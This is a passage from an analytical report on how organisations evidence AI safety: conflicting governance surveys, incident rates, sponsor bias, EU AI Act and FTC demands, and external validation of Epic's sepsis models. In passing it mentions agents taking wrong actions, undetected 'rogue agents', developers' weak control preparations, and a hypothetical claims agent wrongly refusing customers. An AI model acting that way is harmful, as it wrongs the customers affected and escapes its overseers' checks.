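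### Policy rates from 25 to 98 per cent

EY's 98 per cent looks strange beside other surveys. According to AI, Data & Analytics Network's *Less than half of businesses have an AI governance policy*, only 43 per cent of organisations had one in a survey of more than 200 professionals by PEX Network, which covers business transformation. The same article cites a lower figure from ISACA, a professional association for IT governance. Accounting Today's *Many expect to use AI agents* collects two more, from the accountancy firm EisnerAmper and the software company AuditBoard. With the Cloud Security Alliance's result from 2025, the list runs:

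| Survey | Respondents | What they had to have | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| EY | Senior decision-makers at large US public companies | A formal AI governance policy | 98% |
| PEX Network | Professionals | An AI governance policy | 43% |
| EisnerAmper | Not described | An AI policy | 36% |
| ISACA | IT and business professionals in Europe | A formal, comprehensive AI policy | 31% |
| Cloud Security Alliance | IT and security professionals | Comprehensive AI security policies | 26% |
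| AuditBoard | Not described | A fully implemented AI governance programme | 25% |

Chance can't account for this. With 200 respondents, sampling error on 43 per cent is about seven points either way.

Definitions explain some of the difference between the figures. The criteria get stricter down the table, from having a policy to having fully implemented a programme. PEX Network found that another 25 per cent of organisations were still implementing a policy, and their executives could honestly answer yes to a looser question. The Cloud Security Alliance's figure would have risen from 26 to 90 per cent, close to EY's, if it had also included partial guidelines and unfinished policies.

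Company size probably matters more. A public company worth over a billion dollars has a legal department, outside auditors and investors who ask about AI, and writing a policy is the easiest way to answer them. Many smaller businesses have none of these. EY also ran its survey later than the others, after companies had faced another year of pressure to write a policy. Respondents' seniority may contribute too, since an executive who approved a policy remembers it and an employee may never have seen it. None of these surveys varied one factor at a time, so they can't show how much of the 55-point gap between EY and PEX Network is due to size, timing or wording.

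Surveys that ask about maturity instead of policies depend even more on the respondent's judgement. Deloitte, another of the large accountancy and consulting firms, found that 21 per cent of companies had a mature model for governing autonomous agents, according to Accounting Today. That is far below the 74 per cent that planned to deploy agents within two years, but close to the 23 per cent that were using them at least moderately at the time. The figures don't show whether the companies with mature governance were largely the ones using agents. If they were, governance was keeping up fairly well with use, but if they were different companies, the mature models covered very little of it.

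ServiceNow, which sells software for managing work inside companies, publishes an Enterprise AI Maturity Index with scores out of 100. The Pioneer's *Only 22% Indian firms have AI governance* (2026) reports that the company surveyed 4,500 senior leaders, 350 of them in India. India scored 55 for governance, compared with 78 for a group called "APAC Pacesetters". The Pacesetters are the region's leaders, so any national average would probably be lower. However, India had one of the highest scores in McKinsey's 2025 survey, and the two indexes give quite different impressions of Indian companies.

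### Incident rates from 8 to 99 per cent

Incidents should be the best check on maturity scores, because they are closer to what a customer means by safety. But the surveys' incident figures differ even more. These figures come from McKinsey, EY's American survey, two other EY surveys, and *Responsible AI (RAI) is not just desirable, but essential* by Infosys, an Indian IT services company. EY (2025) surveyed 975 top executives at companies with over $1 billion in revenue. In December 2026, EconoTimes reported on EY's poll with Oxford Economics of 1,754 business and government leaders.

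| Survey | What counted | Share of organisations |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, 2026 | An AI-related incident | About 8% |
| EY, September 2026 | An AI incident with material negative effects | 36% |
| Infosys | An AI-related incident in the past two years | 95% |
| EY, October 2025 | A financial loss from AI-related risks | 99% |
| EY, December 2026 | An agent problem or near miss that needed intervention in the past year | 99% |

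The 99 per cent figure from December 2026 is the easiest to explain. EY included near misses and did not ask how serious any of them were, so an employee stopping an agent from emailing the wrong customer would count.

EY's 36 per cent is more than four times McKinsey's 8 per cent, even though EY counted only incidents with material harm and McKinsey's wording was broader. The kind of company surveyed may explain the difference. Suppose every AI system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an incident in a year. A company with n systems then has a 1 − 0.999ⁿ chance of at least one, which is about 8 per cent with 80 systems, 18 per cent with the insurer's 200 and 36 per cent with 450. Large public companies could therefore report far more incidents than smaller ones even if each of their systems were just as safe.

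A company that improves its governance may also report more incidents at first, because it detects more of them. An insurer that never checks its refusals can truthfully report that it knows of no wrongful ones, but sampling them every month would uncover some. In McKinsey's survey, the share of organisations with incidents stayed at about 8 per cent while the average maturity score rose. That could mean that governance had no effect, that it prevented some incidents and uncovered others, or that it held the rate steady while companies used more AI.

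An incident rate of 99 per cent is too high to distinguish well-governed companies from badly governed ones. The size of the loss might distinguish them. EY found that 64 per cent had lost more than $1 million, but it linked its governance measures to revenue, savings and staff satisfaction instead. For example, companies that monitored AI in real time were 34 per cent more likely to report revenue growth. Financial gains don't show that an AI system is safe, because a claims agent that wrongly refuses flood claims would also improve an insurer's finances, at least for a while.

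### What the sponsors sell

Most of these surveys come from firms with something to sell to companies worried about their answers. Grant Thornton says openly that it designed its research to identify barriers and that it helps organisations "overcome the barriers it identified". EY offers AI accountability services under the name *Know Your AI* (2023). *AI governance has entered its next phase* (Jackson and McLain, 2026), which presents EY's American survey, was co-written by the deputy leader for AI in EY's assurance business in the Americas. Saviynt, one of the two sponsors of the survey of security chiefs, sells software that controls access to company systems, including access by AI agents.

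A sponsor can shape a survey's message without inventing results, by choosing which questions to ask and which answer to put in the headline. Nearly all the releases give the same account, that companies adopt AI fast and govern it slowly, and that leaders who close the gap prosper. High numbers can support that account as well as low ones. For example, EY's figure of 98 per cent with a policy makes the 26 per cent who can't detect rogue agents more striking.

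Sponsorship is a poor explanation for the clashes, though. EY and Grant Thornton sell similar services, but EY's survey found the highest policy rate of all. The academic survey had Accenture staff among its authors and still reported an unflattering 0.8 per cent. It also listed its likely biases: respondents may want to look good, volunteers may differ from those who decline, and the sample was one of convenience. Commercial surveys share these problems but seldom list them so plainly. A government or statistics office survey of a random sample of all businesses, including small ones, would be a better guide to how common AI policies are, though it would still rely on self-reporting.

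### What executives know about controls

In 2025 EY tested its survey respondents, which is rare in surveys of this kind. It asked 975 executives to pick the appropriate controls for five AI risks, and only 12 per cent answered correctly. Among chief risk officers, who are responsible for managing such risks, 11 per cent did.

digit.fyi explains that the 12 per cent are the executives who got all five risks right. An executive with a 65 per cent chance of getting each risk right would get all five about 12 per cent of the time (0.65⁵ is 0.116). Chief information and technology officers did best, with around a quarter getting all five, which corresponds to about a 76 per cent chance on each risk. So the typical executive may know quite a lot about controls and still get one or two of the five wrong.

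But one or two wrong answers out of five are enough to cast doubt on the rest of the survey. The same executives reported that their companies had, on average, put in place seven of EY's ten responsible-AI measures. If they often can't tell which control fits which risk, some of them probably can't tell whether the controls they reported work. *AI adoption outpaces governance as risk awareness among the C-suite remains low* (2025), EY's first survey in the series, had reported a few months earlier that only a third of companies had responsible controls for their current AI models. Companies can't have changed that much over one summer, so the difference seems more likely to come from the wording of the question.

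The insurer's board could apply this idea before accepting a score of three for risk management. It could ask the claims director which control would catch a misread clause on gradual damage, then ask to see last month's results for that control.

### Grades from outside

An outside grader removes the most obvious problem with self-report, which is that organisations mark their own work. Two non-profits grade the companies that develop the most capable models. For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute has a panel of independent experts grade developers on an American school scale. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the best overall grade among eight companies, a C+, and no company got above a D for its preparations to keep control of far more capable AI. SaferAI, based in France, rates how developers manage risk, and none scored above 35 per cent in its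 2025 ratings.

These marks are much harsher than executives' assessments of themselves, but the comparison proves little because the organisations and the questions were different. The graders judged a handful of AI developers against what it would take to manage extreme risks, while the consultancies asked banks, manufacturers and hospitals whether they had a governance committee. An overall C+ that includes a D also hides a weak area, as Firm A's 2.6 does.

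A bigger problem for outside graders is that they work mostly from what companies publish. A company that writes a thorough safety framework and ignores it could score higher than one that tests carefully but publishes nothing. For example, a grader with only the public version of Anthropic's August risk report could not have learned what METR learned from the private version. The Index also sends companies a questionnaire, so it still relies partly on self-report.

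Even this much is missing for ordinary deployers. An insurer doesn't publish how its claims agent works, and investigators in New York found few published bias audits even though a law requires some employers to post them. Anyone grading deployers from outside would need access as well as independence, and would then be doing something close to an audit.

### Linking scores to later incidents

The surveys contain a few hints that governance reduces harm. In McKinsey's 2025 edition, 22 per cent of companies that had invested in responsible AI reported fewer AI incidents as a benefit, about half the share that reported greater efficiency. A stronger hint comes from EY's December 2026 survey, in which 6 per cent of organisations had monitoring, detection and recovery for most or all of their agents. Of the organisations in this group that had seen an agent take a wrong action, 77 per cent said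 they had stopped every such action before it took effect, compared with 62 per cent of the other organisations that had seen one, EconoTimes reports.

Customers would care whether a wrong action was stopped. An organisation with poor detection will also miss some of the errors that got through, which makes the 62 per cent look better than it should, so the real difference could be wider. But the same people reported both the controls and the results, and 6 per cent of 1,754 is only about 105 organisations, so the 15-point gap represents about 16 organisations at most.

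A proper study would score organisations first and count failures afterwards. It could work like this for insurers with AI claims agents:

1. Each insurer fills in an ordinary maturity questionnaire. Outside assessors score it separately, with access to its records. The researchers lock both sets of scores away.
2. The researchers fix one definition of a wrongful refusal for all the insurers.
3. Every three months, handlers from outside the insurer decide a random sample of its refusals afresh. An insurer that never looks for errors then can't appear safe.
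4. After two years the researchers compare error rates, allowing for the insurer's size, the number of claims and the kind of property it covers.

Scoring governance before measuring outcomes matters because companies often tighten their governance after something goes wrong, which can make good governance look harmful in a one-off survey.

The third step is expensive, but asking each company once a year whether it had had an incident would require a large number of companies. If 36 per cent of badly governed companies had an incident in a year, and good governance cut this by a third, a study would need about 230 companies in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. At McKinsey's rate of 8 per cent, it would need nearly 1,400 in each. Only about 40 of McKinsey's 500 organisations had any incident, too few to show whether the mature ones did better. Sampling decisions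 gives researchers hundreds of observations from every insurer and doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report incidents.

The researchers should also check whether a maturity score predicts errors better than the insurer's size does. If only the assessors' scores did, insurers could stop filling in questionnaires. One or two items, such as whether anyone re-decides a sample of refusals each month, might predict errors better than the average of all the others.

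## Why organisations rely on policies, supplier statements and launch results

Re-deciding a sample of refusals each month would tell the insurer's board a lot and wouldn't be very expensive, so it is odd that such checks aren't routine. Reviewing 300 refusals at half an hour each takes 150 hours, which costs £9,000 at £60 an hour. Yet the large companies that Reuel and colleagues surveyed scored far better on policies and committees than on working safeguards.

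Organisations may rely on policies, supplier statements and launch results because testing isn't worth the cost for most systems, or because launch deadlines leave no time for it. Policies and certificates may also exist mainly to impress outsiders, or customers and regulators may not ask for test results. These reasons can all be partly true, but they call for different remedies. For example, cheaper tests would help a company that is short of money or time, but not one that doesn't want to know the results.

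### Cheap rules and low-risk uses

Organisations are sensible to write the policy first. The insurer can't test whether its claims agent wrongly refuses too many customers until someone has decided how many is too many. A policy also takes little work to write, and most of the 200 AI systems it covers probably can't do much damage. A tool that summarises internal meetings hardly needs a monthly sample, and the supplier's launch score may be enough evidence for it.

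IBM (2026) and the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 2,000 senior technology executives between January and April 2026. Their organisations had an average of 54 incidents a year in which a person had to correct an AI agent. IBM classed about 17 per cent of these, or nine a year, as severe because they took more than four hours to contain. Containment time is a better measure of trouble for the IT department than of harm to customers, so the other 45 were not necessarily minor. For example, a claims handler might need only ten minutes to reverse a wrongly refused insurance claim, even if the family had already spent three months without a kitchen.

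A sensible way to save money on testing is to sort AI systems by risk, then spend the testing budget on the few that matter. Many companies do this sorting. *Your employees are already using AI tools you never approved* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that risk classification and impact assessment were the most common governance activities in a survey by OneTrust, which sells AI governance software.

The evidence on whether organisations then test their risky systems well is less encouraging. Reuel and colleagues' survey found low scores for working safeguards, and those scores covered only risks that the companies' own executives had called relevant. A relevant risk may not be a serious one, but a wish to save effort probably doesn't fully explain the low scores.

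Whether a test is worth its cost also depends on whose gains and losses are counted. Suppose 12 of the month's 400 refusals are wrong and each of those customers was owed £8,000. Together they lose £96,000 a month, so a £9,000 check that could uncover most of it is well worth the cost from their side. The insurer, however, would spend £9,000 on the check and then make larger payouts. Complaints and lawsuits would change the insurer's calculation, but only if customers find out that their refusals were wrong. A company can therefore save money by not testing, even when the test would be well worth its cost to everyone taken together.

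### Launch dates and slow reviews

Many executives say that speed comes first. Atomik Research surveyed 500 leaders at large US technology companies in January and February 2026 for EY's Technology Pulse Poll. EY's *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) reports that 85 per cent said their organisation put speed to market ahead of exhaustive vetting. The leaders also said that 52 per cent of department-level AI projects had no formal approval or oversight.

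EY's 85 per cent figure shows that few technology companies aim for perfection before launch. It doesn't show that 85 per cent of them skimp on tests, because EY offered only two options. One was speed and "iterative innovation", with the company managing regulatory and ethical risks as the technology evolves in use. The other was "exhaustive pre-launch vetting and total regulatory alignment". A company that tests a product well for a month and then monitors it carefully would have to choose speed, since its vetting isn't exhaustive.

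EY's question about authority is more informative. Half of the leaders said that the people in charge of AI governance or ethics could halt an important project on their own if it failed the company's safety and ethical standards. Another 42 per cent said that this would take the board or the chief executive. A board may reasonably want a say before anyone stops a product that earns millions, but a tester with a bad result then has to persuade people who may already have announced the launch date. Managers can also easily cut a test if its result can't stop a project.

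Some companies have also lost track of what they are running, so they can't test all of it. In IBM's survey, 70 per cent of executives said teams across the business were deploying technology faster than the IT department could track it, and 77 per cent said AI adoption was outpacing governance.

Where reviews do take place, they cause delays. EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026) reports that the OneTrust survey covered 1,200 senior decision-makers at organisations with revenue of at least $100 million. Ninety-six per cent said that governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one AI project in the previous year, though a company with many projects is almost certain to have at least one delay. Pogorelec adds that projects involving agents were delayed most often. This is mildly reassuring, because agents can do the most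 without a person's approval.

A slow review can even reduce testing. In the same survey, 33 per cent had seen employees use unapproved AI, which gets no review, because approved tools or processes weren't available quickly enough. In OneTrust's survey from the year before, which Smith (2025) covers in *OneTrust Research & Product Updates Show Need for AI Governance*, the reasons for delay included late reviews (44 per cent), manual reviews (37 per cent) and approval bottlenecks (37 per cent). A company could fix all of these without testing less. OneTrust has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it is plausible, and the problem seems to persist. Only 24 per cent of the more than 1,750 senior leaders KPMG surveyed in February 2026 had integrated risk management into strategy and the technology lifecycle, according to EconoTimes.

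IBM also reports that organisations with controls built into their AI systems deployed 16 times as many agents as those relying on manual governance, and had 25 per cent fewer incidents. This suggests that speed and control need not conflict, although a company with excellent engineers might well deploy more agents and have fewer incidents for that reason alone.

In EY's *C-suites Prioritize AI Trust and Data Control Over Deployment Speed* (2026), other executives say they willingly accept slower rollouts and higher overheads to secure company data, govern autonomous systems and depend less on a single supplier. Securing data and avoiding dependence on one supplier largely protect the company itself, so a leader who would wait for a data-security check might not wait for a check on wrongful refusals. Leaders' statements are also weaker evidence than their actions, and nearly half the companies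 in EY's September survey had bypassed governance to meet a deadline.

Deadlines explain a test skipped before launch much better than one still missing a year later. The claims agent went on sale fourteen months ago, and sampling last month's refusals wouldn't delay anything. Deadlines could still be part of the reason, because the insurer's few specialists may have moved on to the next urgent launch. But if the insurer took no sample for a whole year, something else was probably discouraging it.

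### Structures built for outsiders

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many of their departments, job titles and procedures because society sees them as signs of a proper organisation, whether or not they help with the work. These formal structures earn legitimacy, which brings in money and support. For example, a bank without a risk committee would look negligent even if the committee had never achieved anything. Some AI governance programmes fit this theory closely.

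Such structures often get in the way of the work or cost more than they return. Organisations cope by keeping the formal structure and letting the daily work go on separately, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Managers avoid inspecting the work closely because an inspection would reveal the gap between the two, and everyone assumes in good faith that everyone else is doing their job. On this theory, even an insurer whose staff are all honest would want a responsible-AI policy but not a sample of refusals, because the policy wins outsiders' approval and the sample could show that nobody follows it.

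Outside auditors don't necessarily solve the problem. Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, described in *The Audit Society* (1997) how auditing had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors couldn't easily judge surgery or teaching, so they checked whether the organisation had a system for controlling quality. Organisations responded by building systems that auditors could check. Power thought these systems could become separated from the real work, so that audits reassured people but gave them little information. He also thought audits might come to dominate the work, with staff concentrating on whatever left a record. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit raises similar concerns because the auditors examine the supplier's management system, not the claims agent's decisions.

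Interviews with people who work on responsible AI support part of this account. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) studied technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development, and found that policies, practices and outcomes were decoupled. The workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches, and found ethics hard to quantify where managers set goals in numbers. Frequent reorganisations cut them off from colleagues they depended on, and raising a problem was a personal risk. These obstacles weren't mainly about keeping up appearances. An earlier interview study, *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021), found that companies' decisions were often only reactions to outside pressure.

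*An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examines one multinational with more than 50 largely independent business units. Some of the researchers worked for the luxury group LVMH and the others for Stanford. The company had issued a responsible-AI charter that applied to every unit, but in 2024 it was still developing a central way to check whether the units complied. Some units measured fairness when they evaluated their models, while others measured only performance. A unit might deal with an incident itself without telling the rest of the company what it had learned.

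The study suggests a more innocent cause than what a sociologist might call decoupling. The teams had tools for assessing fairness but often didn't know which measures mattered for their own product or whom to ask. Almost 60 per cent of McKinsey's respondents also blamed gaps in knowledge and training. For some risks, there is no settled way to monitor a live system. The study's researchers relied on interviews, written answers and documents, and had no direct access to the systems' data or code, so they couldn't tell whether AI systems behaved better in the units with better procedures.

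*Where Are the AI Governance Roles?* (Frimpong and Botchey, 2026) surveyed senior managers at 351 organisations and found that AI governance roles, where they existed, often lacked authority and resources. One of its four types of organisation is "symbolic governance". The study recruited organisations partly by searching for public signs of AI governance, such as job advertisements, so these roles are probably even rarer elsewhere. A role without authority may exist for show, but it may also be too new to have gained authority.

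Managers often know that practice departs from policy. In KESQ's *79% of company execs say employees work around their AI governance policies* (2026), 91 per cent of executive leaders said that their organisation had such policies, and 79 per cent of executives said that employees worked around them. Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts that executives would know this and leave things as they are, but the survey did not ask what they did when they found out.

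### What buyers and regulators request

Organisations may also produce weak evidence because that is what buyers and regulators ask for. If a buyer sends a questionnaire asking for a supplier's AI policy and ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the supplier will send those two documents. If the buyer asked for last month's error rate on claims like its own, the supplier would have to measure it or refuse and risk losing the sale. An employer can also comply with New York City's Local Law 144 without finding out whether its hiring tool treats disabled applicants fairly or picks good staff.

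The EU's AI Act will ask for much more. Its most detailed duties concern high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, and it divides the work between providers and deployers roughly as follows:

| Subject | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Tests the system before sale, against measures and thresholds set in advance | Has no general duty to test accuracy on its own cases |
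| Instructions | States the system's accuracy and known risks | Uses the system as the instructions say |
| Human oversight | Designs the system so that people can oversee it | Assigns people with the competence, training and authority to do so |
| After sale | Collects and analyses data on performance throughout the system's life | Monitors the system following the instructions, and reports risks and serious incidents |
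| Records | Keeps technical documentation for ten years | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |

For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, the provider assesses its own compliance, with no outside body involved. Some deployers, including public bodies and lenders that use AI to score credit, must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before first use. That assessment describes who might be harmed and what the deployer would do about it, so it needn't contain test results.

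An employer that buys a recruitment tool could therefore meet most of its duties with the supplier's documents, a trained overseer and six months of logs. If organisations mainly produce what the law requires, the Act should greatly improve suppliers' evidence but improve evidence about each deployment much less. The home-insurance claims agent probably falls outside these rules, because the only insurance uses on the high-risk list are risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies.

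None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU planned to apply most of them from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards companies need weren't ready, and in 2026 it postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

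The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has instead demanded documents that companies already hold. In October 2026 it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, each more than 50 pages long. The agency wanted documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News, whose report *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) dates the start of the probe to that summer. On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

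The FTC investigates unfair and deceptive practices, so it makes sense to ask for marketing materials and incident records together. The FTC can then compare what a company told its customers with what the company's own files show. It also expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for factual claims. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate. According to the FTC, the detector was 53 per cent accurate on general-purpose content in independent testing.

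A rule against deception gives companies a reason to test before they publish a performance figure, but the easiest way to avoid enforcement action is to publish no figure. "We are committed to responsible AI" is much harder to disprove than "96 per cent accurate", and a company that has never tested its product has no poor results to hand over. Investigations like the FTC's could therefore lead to vaguer statements as well as better tests, unless a regulator or customer also insists on seeing results.

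### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts something that researchers could check:

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Companies test their risky systems and skip the harmless ones | Risky systems go untested as often as harmless ones |
| Speed | Testing catches up after launch, and quicker tests lead to more testing | Systems remain untested long after the rush is over |
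| Appearances | Companies pay for what outsiders can see, and bad results in private change nothing | Companies test without telling anyone and fix what they find |
| Demand | Testing rises soon after a buyer or regulator asks for results | Companies send the same documents whatever anyone asks for |

Organisations may rely on policies, supplier statements and launch results because they care mainly about appearances, or because nobody has asked them for more. These explanations are hard to separate because both predict a burst of activity when a regulator asks for something. Suppose a regulator requires 40 insurers to report what share of their claim refusals are wrongful, and has outside claims handlers re-decide a random sample at each insurer. If the insurers had only been waiting for someone to ask, their figures should roughly match the handlers', and they should correct the errors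 they find. If they care mainly about appearances, they will report reassuring figures while the handlers find as many wrongful refusals as before.

The best existing evidence suggests that demand for audits matters when someone checks the results. In the Gujarat experiment, plants polluted less once auditors had reason to report truthfully to a regulator that could punish polluters. New York also required audits, but it enforced the law weakly, and few employers published any. Neither case involved an organisation deciding whether to test its own AI after launch, so the evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive.

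The AI Act's new dates allow a better test, because from December 2027 the Act will cover recruitment tools but probably not home-insurance claims agents. Researchers could start recording now what share of deployers of each have measured the error rate on their own cases in the past three months. If, for example, the share rose from 20 to 60 per cent for recruitment tools and from 20 to 35 per cent for claims agents, a general improvement would account for about 15 points of the 40-point rise for recruitment tools and the law for perhaps 25. If deployers of recruitment tools improved only their paperwork, that would support the prediction that companies do what the Act requires of deployers and little more.

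Because the 2026 guidance is unenforceable, American banks' response to it may show why they validate their models. They presumably find the results useful if they carry on as before, but if they cut back, they had been doing at least some of the validation for the examiners.

A large buyer could run an experiment without waiting for any of this. It could ask a randomly chosen half of its AI suppliers for recent test results on work like its own, and ask the other half for their policies as usual. A year later, it could check which group tests more. The experiment would cost little more than sending the requests. Some suppliers would refuse to provide results, and the buyer would then have to decide how far to trust their assurances.

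## Can a supplier's assurances replace the deployer's own tests?

Buyers often have good reasons to trust a supplier's tests. The supplier built the claims agent, knows where earlier versions failed, and can hire specialists whom one insurer couldn't keep busy. It can also share the cost among its customers. Showing that fewer than 1 in 10,000 refusals are wrong takes 30,000 trials without an error. At £30 each, they would cost £900,000. Split among 100 insurers, the cost is £9,000 each, which is what one insurer would pay to check 300 of its own refusals.

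Small buyers may have too few cases to learn much from their own tests. If a hospital has 40 cases of sepsis a year and its warning software catches 24, the true detection rate could be between about 45 and 74 per cent. Buyers also can't usually look inside the product. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that a business deploying an agent it has bought can't inspect the behaviour of the underlying model.

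The supplier is therefore the right party to test for rare faults in the model itself. But most of its 30,000 refusals would come from other insurers, which have different customers and give the agent different instructions.

### What the documents leave out

A buyer who asks for evidence of safety typically gets some of these:

| Document | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| System card (the developer's report on its own tests) | How the model or product behaved in those tests | The insurer's instructions, its customers' letters, and the tools and permissions it gave the agent |
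| Security report, often a SOC 2 report by an accountant | Whether the supplier's controls protect the data it holds | Whether the agent decides claims correctly |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | That the supplier has a process for managing AI risks | The agent's error rate |
| Contract | What the supplier must do, and what it owes if it fails | Any measurement of the agent |

None of the four covers how people use the system, such as whether a reviewer upholds every refusal. SOC 2 reports do usually list the controls that the supplier expects its customers to operate, but an insurer that files the report without reading that list may not realise that it is responsible for removing former employees' accounts.

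HubSpot's Breeze, which lets companies build agents from templates, shows how the work is divided between supplier and customer. According to Staufer and colleagues, HubSpot documents its compliance with security and privacy standards and reports that an outside firm tried to break into the product, but gives no methods or results. The customer configures the agent and decides which actions need a person's approval. Approval is required by default, but agents that start automatically can run without it. Staufer and colleagues call an agent built this way a "joint product" of the platform and the business, neither of which fully sees what the other contributed.

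### Epic's sepsis model at Michigan

Hospitals have tested a supplier's claim more thoroughly than any other kind of deployer has. Epic Systems, whose record software more than half of US hospitals use, sold a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care* noted that it didn't need approval from the Food and Drug Administration and that nobody had a formal system for monitoring it across hospitals.

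*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. The study measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the study found 0.63.

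Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 of them, or two-thirds. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, and only about 12 per cent of those stays involved sepsis. It did flag 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics in time, roughly one for every 38 stays with an alert.

University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic based its figures on sepsis cases identified from billing records, and dated onset to the moment a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and excluded scores that came after a doctor had already acted. A score that rises after the doctor has ordered tests looks accurate but gives the doctor no new information. In a later Michigan study of the same model, accuracy was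 87 per cent when the researchers counted predictions from the whole stay, 62 per cent when they counted only those made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 53 per cent when they counted only those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture (Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*).

Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low threshold and that each health system has to set its own. The first point doesn't explain the AUC of 0.63, because the AUC is calculated across all possible thresholds. The second is true, but it is an odd defence from a supplier whose customers were relying on its figures. A hospital can only choose a sensible threshold by testing the model on its own patients.

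The same model did much better in some other places. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports outside results ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The model performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, patients got antibiotics faster and did better with Epic's warnings, without an increase in harmful treatment (Siwicki, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*). A hospital that read only the Michigan study could have switched off a useful tool.

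### The second sepsis model

Epic had begun work on a new model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in August 2022. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that Epic also adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis. In a bigger change, Epic now recommended training the model on a hospital's own data before clinical use, according to company documents obtained by the health news site STAT (*Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*). STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory* reports that some hospitals had meanwhile turned the alerts off.

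The new model has now had its own outside test. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems after the model went live. They compared the systems at whatever threshold caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases:

| Health system | AUC | Threshold needed (0–100) | Alerted patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out for lack of a reliable early score |
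|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory, Atlanta | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

Epic's own accuracy figure for this model, 0.83 to 0.86, was about right, but Michigan couldn't have used it to decide where to set its alerts. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed more than the intended 40 per cent of cases, probably a lot more. The headline accuracy also doesn't reflect the differences in the last column. The model isn't reliable in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so hospitals with slower laboratories have more patients who become septic before they have a usable score.

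The new model outperformed the old one at all four health systems, but all four had first tuned it on their own patients, so the study doesn't show how it performs without that tuning. The results may also slightly overstate its performance, because an alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of how the researchers identified sepsis. They did not measure whether fewer patients died.

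By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second model. More than 100 organisations were still using the first.

### Which hospitals check what they buy

The American Hospital Association asks hospitals each year what share of their predictive models they have evaluated on data from their own hospital or health system. Nong and colleagues analysed the 2023 answers from 2,425 hospitals. About 65 per cent used predictive models, and of those, 61 per cent had evaluated them for accuracy and 44 per cent for bias, according to the University of Minnesota. Hospitals that built their own models, and so knew more about how they were made, were more likely to test them than hospitals using models from their record-software supplier (Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*).

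*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a US government brief, adds the 2024 answers, with 82 per cent of hospitals with predictive AI reported to have checked accuracy and 74 per cent bias. Most of the apparent one-year jump from Nong and colleagues' figures comes from a difference in counting. The 82 per cent includes hospitals that had checked only a few of their models. Nong and colleagues' figures are close to the brief's 2023 figures for hospitals that had checked all or most of their models, which were 63 per cent for accuracy and 44 per cent for bias. On that stricter count, the 2024 figures were 71 and 57 per cent, still a decent improvement.

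The averages hide large differences between hospitals. These are the shares that had checked all or most of their models in 2024:

| Hospitals using predictive AI | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after launch |
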